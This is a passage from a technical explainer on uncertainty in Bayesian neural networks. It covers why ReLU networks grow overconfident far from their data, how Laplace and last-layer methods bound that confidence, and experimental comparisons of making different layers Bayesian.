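Temperature scaling doesn't stop confidence from tending to 100% far from the data, because dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ replaces each $g_j$ with $g_j/T$, which is still positive. With $T = 10$, an input has to be roughly ten times as far away to reach the same confidence. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it can't improve the AUROC. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because confidence is high on inputs far from the data.

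Radial basis function networks and networks with layer normalisation behave differently. In a radial basis function network, each unit's output depends on the distance to one training point and fades to zero as that distance grows. Far from all the data, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities become nearly uniform. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed mean and variance for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies this case. If only ordinary layers follow the normalisation, the logits can't grow without limit, but they can still be large enough to give high confidence. In a two-class problem, a logit of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

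### Why the last layer's uncertainty keeps pace

The feature map of a ReLU network also consists of linear pieces. Once the scaled input has entered its final region, the features are $\phi(\delta x) = \delta Ux + c$ for some matrix $U$ and vector $c$. Let the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average logit, $\mu^\top\phi$, then grows in proportion to $\delta$. So does its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$. Putting both into the probit formula and dividing top and bottom by $\delta$ gives

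$$|z(\delta x)| = \frac{\bigl|\mu^\top (Ux + c/\delta)\bigr|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\delta^2} + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux + c/\delta)^\top \Sigma\,(Ux + c/\delta)}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|\mu^\top Ux|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top \Sigma\,(Ux)}}.$$

The limit is finite, so confidence settles below 100%.

Each draw of the last-layer weights gives an ordinary network, which far from the data assigns almost all its probability to one class. That class may differ between draws, so the averaged confidence approaches the share of draws that predict the most common class.

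Suppose the average logit is $4\delta$ and its variance is $v\delta^2$, so that

$$z = \frac{4\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v\, \delta^2}}.$$

| Scale $\delta$ | MAP network | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.75% | 89.8% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 99.985% | 90.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.99% | 90.5% |

With $v = 0.5$ the limit is 99.99%, which for most purposes is no better than 100%. With $v = 8$ the limit is much lower, but so is confidence at the original input. In both columns confidence rises with distance, so the network is more confident about the scaled input than about the original.

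A larger prior variance doesn't always help. In the earlier two-feature classifier, all 100 training examples have features (1, 0). If the network classifies each of them with 99% confidence, which means a logit of 4.6, the curvature for the first weight is about 1. As the prior variance increases, the posterior variance of that weight rises only to the inverse of the curvature, also about 1. Even with an infinite prior variance, confidence on the training examples would only fall to 98%, and confidence on (δ, 0) would still rise towards 99.9% as δ grows.

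Confidence can fall with distance if the network has biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. Suppose the logit is $3 + \delta$ instead of $4\delta$, the 3 is known exactly, and the variance is still $8\delta^2$. At $\delta = 1$, the logit is still 4 and confidence is still 87.7%. As $\delta$ grows, the constant matters less and confidence falls toward 63.7%. Confidence drops this way only if, far from the data, the logit depends on weights that the training examples determine poorly.

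### The two bounds and what they assume

The exact limit depends on the direction in which the input moves. Kristiadi and colleagues derived a bound that holds for all directions. The numerator is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert Ux\rVert$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\lVert Ux\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The length $\lVert Ux\rVert$ cancels, which leaves

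$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence} \;\le\; s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right), \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

For a Gaussian over all the weights, they used the slope $u$ of the network's logit in the final region and the matrix $J$ of its derivatives with respect to every weight:

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence} \;\le\; s\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

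where $s_{\min}(J)$ is the smallest singular value of $J$, a measure of how little a change in the weights can alter the slope. If it is zero, the bound is 100% and says nothing. Making more layers Bayesian doesn't necessarily lower the bound. With the same prior variance, the smallest variance in a larger covariance matrix is usually smaller.

Both theorems apply to two-class ReLU networks and use the probit approximation. The weights treated as random have a Gaussian distribution with positive variance in every direction. The last-layer version requires a fixed feature map. The all-layer version also treats the logit as a linear function of the weights around their trained values, and requires at least as many weights as input dimensions. If the network has no biases, then beyond some distance confidence only increases towards its limit, as in the table.

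Confidence would still have a limit without the probit approximation, but the limit would be different. With $v = 8$, the exact average would approach 92.1% instead of 90.5%, since 92.1% is the probability that a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 8 is positive. With $v = 0.5$, the limit would be above 99.99999%.

The last-layer bound can be far above the actual limit. Suppose the two last-layer weights have means 4 and 1 and variances 0.5 and 8. The bound combines the smaller variance with the length of the whole mean vector, which gives 99.99%. But the actual limit is 63.7% for an input that moves along the second feature alone.

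The bound also applies at every distance, even to the training data, because the 1 under the square root of the probit formula only makes $z$ smaller. If the bound were 60%, the network could never be more than 60% confident on any input. A useful classifier must therefore have a high bound, so its confidence can drop far from the data only in directions where the true limit is well below that bound.

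The proof does not require the Gaussian to be a posterior. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, which contains no information about where the training data lie. Confidence far from the data still settled at a constant below 100%, but predictions near the data lost their structure. The Laplace approximation also lets the network stay confident in directions that the data cover well.

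### Tests on scaled noise

To test the two-class theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues took four image datasets and kept the two classes in each that were hardest for a network to tell apart. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST pair and the larger ResNet-18 on the others. For unfamiliar inputs, they used 2,000 images of uniform noise multiplied by 100, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on unscaled noise.

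On the CIFAR-10 pair, the MAP network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on the scaled noise. Temperature scaling lowered it to 97.6%, and last-layer Laplace lowered it to 50.6%, almost exactly chance. The AUROC was 11.3% for the MAP network with or without temperature scaling, and 99.5% for last-layer Laplace. Last-layer Laplace also lowered mean confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Confidence far from the data had a higher limit on the MNIST pair, where mean confidence on the noise was 67.5%.

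The theorem covers only two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues say that extending it to more is not straightforward. They tested the multi-class case experimentally, using noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives mean confidence on the noise, followed by AUROC. The all-layer version is Kronecker-factored.

| Training data | MAP network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
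| CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 10.9% | 17.4%, 100.0% | 61.8%, 87.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7%, 11.9% | 27.5%, 99.6% | 62.4%, 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5%, 2.8% | 5.9%, 99.9% | 37.1%, 84.2% |
| MNIST | 100.0%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 9.6% | 55.6%, 97.3% |

On three of the four datasets, last-layer Laplace did better than the all-layer version. On MNIST, however, it remained 99.9% confident on the noise, and its AUROC of 9.6% means that it usually ranked the noise as more familiar than real digits. The all-layer version had an AUROC of 97.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the variances in the last-layer Gaussian may have been too small, possibly because of the architecture or the training procedure. If so, MNIST would be a real-world example of the problem in the $v = 0.5$ column, where confidence has a limit but the limit is too high to matter.

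Results from other MNIST networks suggest that training matters. Outlier exposure trains a network to give uniform predictions on images from other datasets. When Kristiadi and colleagues applied last-layer Laplace to an MNIST network trained this way, its confidence on the scaled noise was 66.0% and its AUROC was 95.9%. They also tested an MNIST network trained with ACET, a method from Hein and colleagues that trains for uniform predictions on noise images and on versions of them slightly changed to raise confidence as much as possible. On that network, even all-layer Laplace was about 100% confident, with an AUROC of 0.2%, so treating every layer as Bayesian did not guarantee a low limit either.

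The dependence on weight scaling described earlier can also be large in practice. Pal and Rai took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, randomly rescaled its last-layer features without changing the function it computes, and refitted last-layer Laplace, choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood. Mean confidence on the test images fell from 81.3% for the original network to an average of 56.3% for the ten rescaled copies, while the NLL rose from 0.76 to 1.04. The test images were in-distribution, but the same covariance determines the limit on confidence far from the data. Converting the network to Pal and Rai's standard form before fitting removed the variation between copies. The conversion barely changed the original network's results, because normal training had already left it close to that form.

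### Making the variance grow faster

The limit stays above chance because the logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. If the standard deviation grew faster, the ratio of the logit to its standard deviation would shrink to zero and confidence would fall to chance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, get this faster growth by adding infinitely many ReLU features to a trained Bayesian network.

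With one input, each added feature has the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c)$ and switches on once the input passes its own point $c$. The points are evenly spaced from zero outwards, and a mirror-image set covers the negative side. Every feature has an independent random weight with mean zero. An input at distance $x$ has switched on all the features between zero and $x$, and their combined variance is

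$$\sigma^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}.$$

In a network with a fixed number of features, no new features activate once the input is far enough away, so the variance grows only with the square of the distance. With this method, new features keep activating, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance. If there are several inputs, the method averages the variance over them.

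The added weights have mean zero, so the average logits stay the same. If the data are centred and scaled to lie near the origin, the added variance there is tiny, so the method can leave the existing posterior unchanged. To make a prediction, the method samples logits from the Bayesian network as usual and adds independent Gaussian noise with the extra variance to each. This requires no retraining and little extra computation.

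Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence then tends to $1/C$ for any number of classes $C$ and any input other than the origin. They assumed a Gaussian posterior and a network linearised in its weights, and used a multi-class version of the probit formula. In the two-class case, $z$ shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. With a variance of $0.01\,\delta^3$ added to the $v = 0.5$ example, confidence is still 97.5% at $\delta = 1$. It rises to 99.97% at 10, then falls to 99.5% at 100, 88% at 1,000 and 65% at 10,000. A larger added variance would make confidence fall at a smaller $\delta$, but would also reduce it near the data.

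In the paper's test, noise images multiplied by 2,000 had a mean confidence of 64.5% under an all-layer Laplace approximation trained on CIFAR-10. The extension reduced this to 29.9%, and on SVHN it reduced confidence from 63.4% to 27.5%. Both results are still above the chance level of 10%, probably because each prediction averaged only ten draws. If each draw puts nearly all its probability on one of ten classes at random, the most frequent class receives 27.5% of the draws on average.

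### Images stay within a limited range

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but the problem it describes still occurs. When they clipped the pixels of the scaled noise from their experiment back to the valid range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images for every dataset.

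The Bayesian theorems also describe only the limit as $\delta$ grows without bound, while an image can only lie where $\delta$ is small. In the $v = 0.5$ example, the Bayesian network's confidence at $\delta = 1$ is within a percentage point of the MAP network's.

In the 2020 tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, last-layer Laplace gave only small gains in ranking on real images from other datasets. It raised the AUROC by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points across eight pairs of datasets, with the smallest gain on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair mentioned earlier. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg credited the work with a measurable reduction in overconfidence, which describes these results better than the word "fixes" in the 2020 paper's title.

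A low limit on confidence far from the data does not prevent near certainty on noise images within the valid pixel range. Kristiadi and colleagues started from noise images and adjusted the pixels, within that range, to make the MAP network as confident as possible. Last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% confident on these images, with an AUROC of 9.1%, and the all-layer version was 99.2% confident. When they repeated the procedure on noise multiplied by 2,000, without keeping the pixels in range, the last-layer version was 17.4% confident.

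The infinite-feature extension adds negligible variance near the data, so it had little effect on images in its original form. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also placed the new features on the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixel space. They measured what share of unfamiliar images the network accepted when the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For MNIST, the extension reduced this share from 99.7% to zero on plain noise and from 19.1% to 1.3% on pictures of clothing. On handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, the share fell only from 23.3% to 21.9%.

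On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the extension did not improve the AUROC, which was 96.3% without it and 96.2% with it. Those figures come from a version tuned only on familiar validation images. Tuning on noise images as well reduced mean confidence on SVHN from 47.0% to 40.6%, but the AUROC fell slightly to 95.8%, and the calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the method having only one adjustable variance per layer, which causes the same difficulty as a single prior variance.

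## Does making more layers Bayesian improve the uncertainty?

Making more layers Bayesian does not reliably improve the uncertainty. It tends to increase the variance, but in many experiments making a well-chosen part of the network Bayesian has worked as well as making all of it Bayesian. Making only the last layer Bayesian has generally worked less well, especially in regression on inputs in gaps in the training data.

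### What fixed weights can hide

On a strict Bayesian view, every unknown weight should have a distribution. Fixing a weight at its trained value treats that value as known exactly, although other values might fit the data equally well. A partially Bayesian network is then only an approximation to a fully Bayesian one, used to save computation.

Take a network with a single ReLU unit, whose prediction is $w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$. Its trained values are $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, and all 100 training examples have $x = 1$. Raising $w$ a little and lowering $b$ to match leaves the prediction at $x = 1$ unchanged, but changes it at $x = 10$. Suppose the noise variance and both prior variances are 1, and linearise the network around its trained weights. The epistemic variance is then:

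| Weights with a distribution | Variance at $x = 1$ | Variance at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ only (last layer) | 0.00990 | 0.99 |
| $w$ and $b$ | 0.00995 | 40.8 |

The two versions agree at the training point, but at $x = 10$ the last layer alone gives about a fortieth of the variance, because it can't represent the trade-off between $w$ and $b$.

In a linearised network with Gaussian weights, giving more weights a distribution never lowers the variance on any input if the prior variances stay the same. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Bayesian last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. But variance can also be too large, so the increase helps only if the network's errors are larger on the inputs where the variance increases.

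### What a few random weights can represent

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, dispute that a fully Bayesian network is the ideal to approximate. Their main theorem applies when feeding Gaussian noise $\eta$ into a continuous function, $y = g(\eta, x)$, can produce the distribution of the label $y$ given the input $x$. A wide enough network with fixed weights and a few random biases before its last layer can then approximate this distribution as closely as one likes on any closed and bounded set of inputs. It usually needs one random bias per component of the label, so one is enough to predict a single quantity.

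In the proof, an early layer passes on both the noise and the input. With ReLU units, each input variable needs two units with fixed biases, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, so that later layers can recover it exactly. Those later layers form an ordinary network, which can approximate any continuous function, including $g$, if it is wide enough. The random biases can keep the same distribution throughout training because the fixed weights shape the noise.

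For example, let the label be $y = x + \eta^2$, which is often slightly above $x$, sometimes far above it and never below it. The later layers only have to learn to square the noise. A network with a Gaussian distribution over its last layer alone cannot represent this skewed distribution. Its prediction $\phi(x)^\top w$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian, and therefore symmetric, at every input, whatever the features are.

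This limitation applies to regression. A classifier can output any class probabilities without random weights, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer one kind of Bayesian classifier to another. The theorem also concerns what a network can represent, not what it will learn. A network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 could represent a wide distribution at an input of 5, but the training data do not determine how wide that distribution should be.

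Making every weight random can reduce what a network can represent, because a layer with only random weights may add noise to the input it passes on. Sharma and colleagues trained a small network in which every weight had a standard deviation of at least 0.25. It failed to match the average of synthetic data, but a network of the same shape in which only one bias was random succeeded.

### Crude inference fails between clusters

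A distribution over all the weights is only useful if it approximates the posterior reasonably well. The approximations that take the least compute treat every weight as independent. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) worked out the resulting limitation exactly for small networks in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

Their first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ such that the straight line between them passes through the origin. For any input $r$ on that line that is closer to the origin than both,

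$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(r) \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\, f(p) + \mathrm{Var}\, f(q).$$

The same bound holds if $p$ and $q$ differ in only one input variable and have opposite signs in that variable, provided $r$ is closer to zero in it than both. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of training data placed this way, it can be at most 0.14 on the part of the line between them that the theorem covers. The theorem does not apply to every line, although the paper's plots for randomly chosen lines look similar.

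A second theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout in the same kind of network, when the inputs are never dropped. The variance is then a convex function of the input, so between any two points it is never higher than the larger of the variances at those points. Both theorems hold for every setting of the approximate posterior, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove the problem.

The output weights are the main cause. For given hidden-layer weights, the variance is a sum of terms $v_i h_i(x)^2$, where $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $v_i$ is the variance of its output weight. Each term is zero on one side of a threshold and curves upwards on the other, so the sum cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends.

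Correlated weights can avoid this limitation. Take three units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with output weights $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, where $s$ is a standard normal variable. Their weighted sum is a tent function with height $s$ at $x = 0$ and zero at $x = \pm 1$, so its variance is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = \pm 1$. If the weights keep their individual variances of 1, 4 and 1 but become independent, the variance is 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 8 at $x = 1$. A Gaussian with a full covariance over only these three last-layer weights can therefore represent uncertainty between clusters that independent Gaussians over every weight in the network cannot.

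With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that independent Gaussians over the weights can then approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance together, as closely as desired, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. In their construction, one unit in the second hidden layer outputs the mean and another outputs the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other weights are almost fixed, so the network is in effect Bayesian only in its last layer.

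However, training did not find such solutions. In regression tests with two clusters of data, mean-field inference and dropout often predicted a standard deviation between the clusters that was about a tenth of that from exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and deeper networks did no better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a compute-intensive sampling method that is the closest practical stand-in for the exact posterior, agreed closely with the infinite-width result at one and two hidden layers. When Foong and colleagues started mean-field training from a solution that already had the right mean and variance, further training removed the uncertainty between the clusters, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

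This can make active learning, which repeatedly labels the example the model is least certain about, work worse than labeling examples at random. On Naval, a dataset about ship propulsion, each model started with 5 labeled examples and 50 more were added. For mean-field networks with one hidden layer, the final error was 0.94 with active learning and 0.15 with random selection. For dropout, the errors were 0.69 and 0.22. Active learning did help the infinitely wide network, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.12 for random selection. With the mean-field networks, active learning had selected no examples from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin. With four hidden layers, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.31 for active learning and 0.32 for random selection.

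Mean-field inference did well on the usual versions of the UCI datasets, a public collection of mostly tabular data, but could fail catastrophically on the gap splits that Foong and colleagues made from the same datasets.

### Expensive sampling does not settle the matter

One possible response to these failures is better inference over all the weights. To examine how good such inference gets in a large network, Sharma and colleagues took three HMC chains that another group had run on CIFAR-10 using 512 specialised processors, and counted the images on which all three predicted the same class.

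The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To check whether having few samples caused the disagreement, Sharma and colleagues redrew samples from a single chain to imitate several chains, and agreement stayed above 94%. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to eight percentage points on some corruptions. The chains had therefore explored different parts of the posterior, and more chains would probably have found others.

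So even here, a "fully Bayesian" network uses one particular approximation to the posterior, and that approximation is least accurate on the unfamiliar images that matter most. Whether the exact posterior would be desirable on such images is a separate question.

### Results for different subsets of weights

Sharma and colleagues then compared partially and fully Bayesian networks under four inference methods, starting with small regression problems with a single input. On about 50 data points, HMC over the first hidden layer alone gave wide uncertainty in the gap between clusters, much like HMC over all the weights, and ran about seven times faster. The partial version's prior variance was the full version's divided by the share of weights that were random, so if 1% of the weights were random, their prior variance would be 100 times as large.

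With mean-field inference on about 1,000 points, the fully Bayesian network had little extra uncertainty in the gap in the data. A network that was Bayesian only in its output layer had far more, with 1/200 as many random parameters. Both used independent Gaussians, so a more flexible posterior does not explain the partial network's advantage.

On UCI data, HMC sampled the weights that were largest after ordinary training and left the others fixed. On random splits, predictions improved as HMC sampled more weights, then changed little. On gap splits, which here held out only the central 10% of the rows, predictions improved at first and then got worse. This is the study's clearest evidence that making all the weights Bayesian can worsen predictions on unfamiliar inputs, because HMC in a small network is about as accurate as inference can be.

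The image experiments compared methods by their NLL on CIFAR-10 test images and corrupted versions of them. A Laplace approximation over just the input and output layers did slightly better than one over the whole network, with a 900th of the random parameters. It also beat a subnetwork of high-variance weights with a full covariance. SWAG continues training at a high learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through. Using SWAG on the whole network improved on the ordinary network, mostly under heavy corruption. Using it on only the input layer and the first block of layers was consistently better than using it on the whole network, which needed 11 times as much memory.

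Mean-field inference in a larger image network gave the following results on uncorrupted test images:

| Layers with a distribution | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
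| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

The fully Bayesian network was worse than the ordinary one on every measure, even though its settings were tuned for it and the partial networks' settings were not tuned for them. Making only the output layer Bayesian did not help either, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the NLL from 0.862 to 0.933. The best result came from making both the output layer and the last block Bayesian.

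These experiments support making only some layers Bayesian more than they support choosing the last layer in particular. The best subset of layers also changed with the inference method, and Sharma and colleagues tried several subsets. Comparing the best of several partial networks with a single fully Bayesian one favors the partial networks. Someone who must choose the layers in advance may not pick the best subset.

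### Early layers can matter more than late ones

In 2025, *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* compared the effect of making different hidden layers Bayesian, using two datasets of molecules and two of materials, with between 437 and 1,184 examples each. In each network, the single output neuron and one of the four hidden layers were Bayesian, and a variant of HMC sampled their weights. Each model started with 5% of the data and received 200 more labels, one at a time, always for the example with the highest predictive variance.

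On the molecular datasets, a network with a Bayesian first hidden layer came close to the fully Bayesian network in accuracy and in how often its 95% intervals contained the true value, and it took little more than a quarter of the computing time. When a later hidden layer was Bayesian instead, the NLL and the coverage of the intervals varied widely from one step to the next. On the materials datasets, the position of the Bayesian layer affected accuracy less and uncertainty more, though the results for steel fatigue showed no clear trend.

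One possible reason is that changing a weight in the first layer changes every later feature, so the sampled networks can differ in their features as well as in how they use them. The 2023 results partly fit this explanation, since HMC over the first hidden layer and SWAG over the first block both did well. But the 2025 study had no version with only the output neuron Bayesian, so it does not show how much the early layer added. It also used its uncertainties to choose among examples from a single dataset, which is easier than recognising inputs from another source.

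Making an early layer Bayesian loses much of the speed of last-layer methods, although linearised predictions avoid repeated passes through the network. Sharma and colleagues used linearised predictions in their Laplace experiments.

### The last layer against full linearisation

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the last layer. The study used the same trained network and gave a Gaussian distribution either to the last layer's weights or to all the weights of the network's linearised version, keeping everything else the same.

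Their theory compares the two by free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, for which lower is better. The theorem makes strong assumptions. The network is untrained and has random weights, its activation function is smooth (which excludes the ReLU), and the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The labels are Gaussian noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. The number of training examples and the width of every layer grow to infinity in a fixed ratio.

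If the inputs are also Gaussian, the free energy cannot fall below $(1 + \ln 2\pi)/2 \approx 1.42$ nats per example. A model reaches this bound by treating every label as independent noise with variance 1, which is correct in this setting. With a suitable prior variance, both versions approach the bound when the layers are very wide compared with the number of examples.

When the examples far outnumber the units in each layer, full linearisation can still approach the limit, but the last layer can't, and its free energy grows without bound as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. A last layer with $d$ features can fit only about $d$ unrelated labels, so the noise term has to account for the rest. The number of weights in the whole network grows with the square of the width, so full linearisation does not run out of parameters in the same way.

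This is the only regime in which the theory favours full linearisation, but it is a common one. Wilson and colleagues give the example of the image network ResNet-50, which has 2,048 last-layer features. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, or 626 per feature. They argue that the last layer's disadvantage comes from the random weights. When they trained networks and recomputed the free energy, it started out higher for the last layer than for full linearisation but ended up lower. The same happened on UCI datasets.

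That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. Once a network fits its training labels, the part of the free energy that measures misfit is close to zero. The remaining term grows with the prior variance of the predictions at the training inputs. With the same prior variance per weight, the version with only a Bayesian last layer always has less of this variance, so its free energy is almost bound to be lower. The result does not show which version has the better uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

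Wilson and colleagues draw a sample by adding random noise to the trained weights and then training the linearised model until it fits the training data again. For classifiers, the targets are the trained network's own outputs. The samples agree on the training data and may disagree elsewhere. If there are more examples than last-layer features and no feature is redundant, only one setting of the last layer's weights fits best, so training to full convergence would return every sample to that setting and leave no uncertainty. In practice many features are nearly redundant, and stopping early preserves variation in the weight directions that barely affect the fit.

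The last-layer method had a better average NLL than full linearisation on seven of nine UCI regression datasets, although many of the differences were within the error bars. The largest clear difference was on the Song dataset, where the last-layer method had an NLL of 0.397 and full linearisation had 0.646.

In the image tests, the main score was the variance of the predicted probabilities across samples. Wilson and colleagues measured how well this score separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from images of another dataset, then repeated the tests with mutual information as the score. The unfamiliar images came from MNIST for the network trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 network, from CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 network, and from a collection of plant photographs for the ImageNet network.

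Neither linearised version was consistently better than the other. Both were consistently among the strongest methods in a comparison that also included Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and an ordinary Laplace approximation, though deep ensembles ranked highest overall. The ImageNet comparison included dropout but left out ensembles and several other methods because they required too much computation.

The language test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The variance separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 84.2% for full linearisation and 82.3% for the last layer. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, so the ranges overlap. Full linearisation took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, while the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes.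 All the reviews came from the same source as the training data, so the test measured only how well the variance identified errors on familiar text.

In Wilson and colleagues' image experiments, deep ensembles did best, and each member of an ensemble learns its own features. This casts doubt on their suggestion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Both linearised versions start from a single trained network, and even the full version allows only small changes to its features. Those changes added little, but the experiments don't rule out a larger benefit from learning different features.

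### Where the last layer was overconfident

The strongest evidence against making only the last layer Bayesian comes from networks whose features were trained jointly with the distribution over the last layer's weights. In *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained the features to maximise the marginal likelihood and found that the features overfit. Training adapts the features so closely to the fitted function that the last layer can represent few other functions. According to Watson and colleagues, the resulting uncertainty is adequate far from the data but too low between data points.

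Their remedy is a prior on the slopes of the prediction, which are how fast it changes with each input. During training, a penalty at slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs keeps the model uncertain about these slopes, and this keeps the features diverse. The table shows test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with leaky ReLU units, on three tasks with gaps in the training data and one ordinary task. The carbon dioxide task leaves out parts of a long measurement record. One robot task holds out a central range of arm positions, and the other uses slow movements for training and fast ones for testing.

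| Method | Carbon dioxide | Robot, new positions | Robot, faster movement | Boston house prices (ordinary split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −15.7 | −199.5 | −39.5 | −2.60 |
| Bayesian last layer | −11.2 | −379.7 | −378.9 | −2.90 |
| Last layer with slope prior | −2.0 | −52.0 | −35.4 | −2.60 |
| Mean-field, all layers | −7.2 | −52.2 | −315.6 | −2.39 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −2.4 | −8.6 | −15.5 | −2.36 |
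| Ensemble | −6.7 | −7.6 | −4.8 | −2.48 |

On the ordinary task the methods performed similarly, but on both robot tasks the Bayesian last layer did worse than a network with no weight distribution. Its average error on the new positions was 3.69, only moderately larger than the ensemble's 3.01, so most of the difference came from uncertainty that was far too narrow. The slope prior helped a great deal, but dropout and ensembles still did much better on the robot tasks.

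Even crude inference over all layers beat inference over the last layer alone in every column. But the ranking depends on the network. With tanh units instead of leaky ReLUs, last-layer inference did better than mean-field inference on three of the four gap tasks in the study.

Watson and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the way the features were trained, not to missing uncertainty about the weights in earlier layers. Their improved model still has fixed weights in all of those layers, and they argue that a distribution over these weights is unnecessary if the features are rich enough.

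Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues do blame the missing layers. Their method estimates how much the earlier weights contribute and adds this to the last layer. For each training input, it computes how the output would respond to a small change in each earlier weight. It then finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts these responses from the last-layer features. The last layer's covariance becomes

$$\Sigma = \Bigl((I + A^\top A)^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

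This is the regression formula for an ordinary Bayesian last layer, except that the prior covariance is $I + A^\top A$ instead of $I$. The new prior is at least as wide in every direction, so the variance is never lower than with the ordinary last layer, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove. The added term $A^\top A$ can widen the prior more in some directions than in others, which increasing a single prior variance cannot do.

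But this correction does not necessarily recover the missing uncertainty. In the one-unit network at the start of this section, the output's rate of response to $b$ and the last-layer feature are both 1 at the training point, so $A = 1$ and the prior variance doubles to 2. At $x = 1$, the corrected variance is 0.00995, which matches the full treatment. At $x = 10$, it is 0.995, barely above the plain last layer's 0.99 and far below the full treatment's 40.8. The correction relies on the relationship between $b$ and the feature at the training point, which does not hold at $x = 10$.

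The method improved on the plain last layer throughout the experiments. For example, the average NLL fell from 3.39 to 3.10 on the Concrete dataset and from 0.92 to 0.75 on Energy. With a network trained on red wines, the AUROC for recognising white wines rose from 88% to 96%. For a CIFAR-10 network, a version that estimates the covariance from a random part of the training data raised the AUROC from 88% to 91% on house numbers and from 62% to 65% on CIFAR-100 images.

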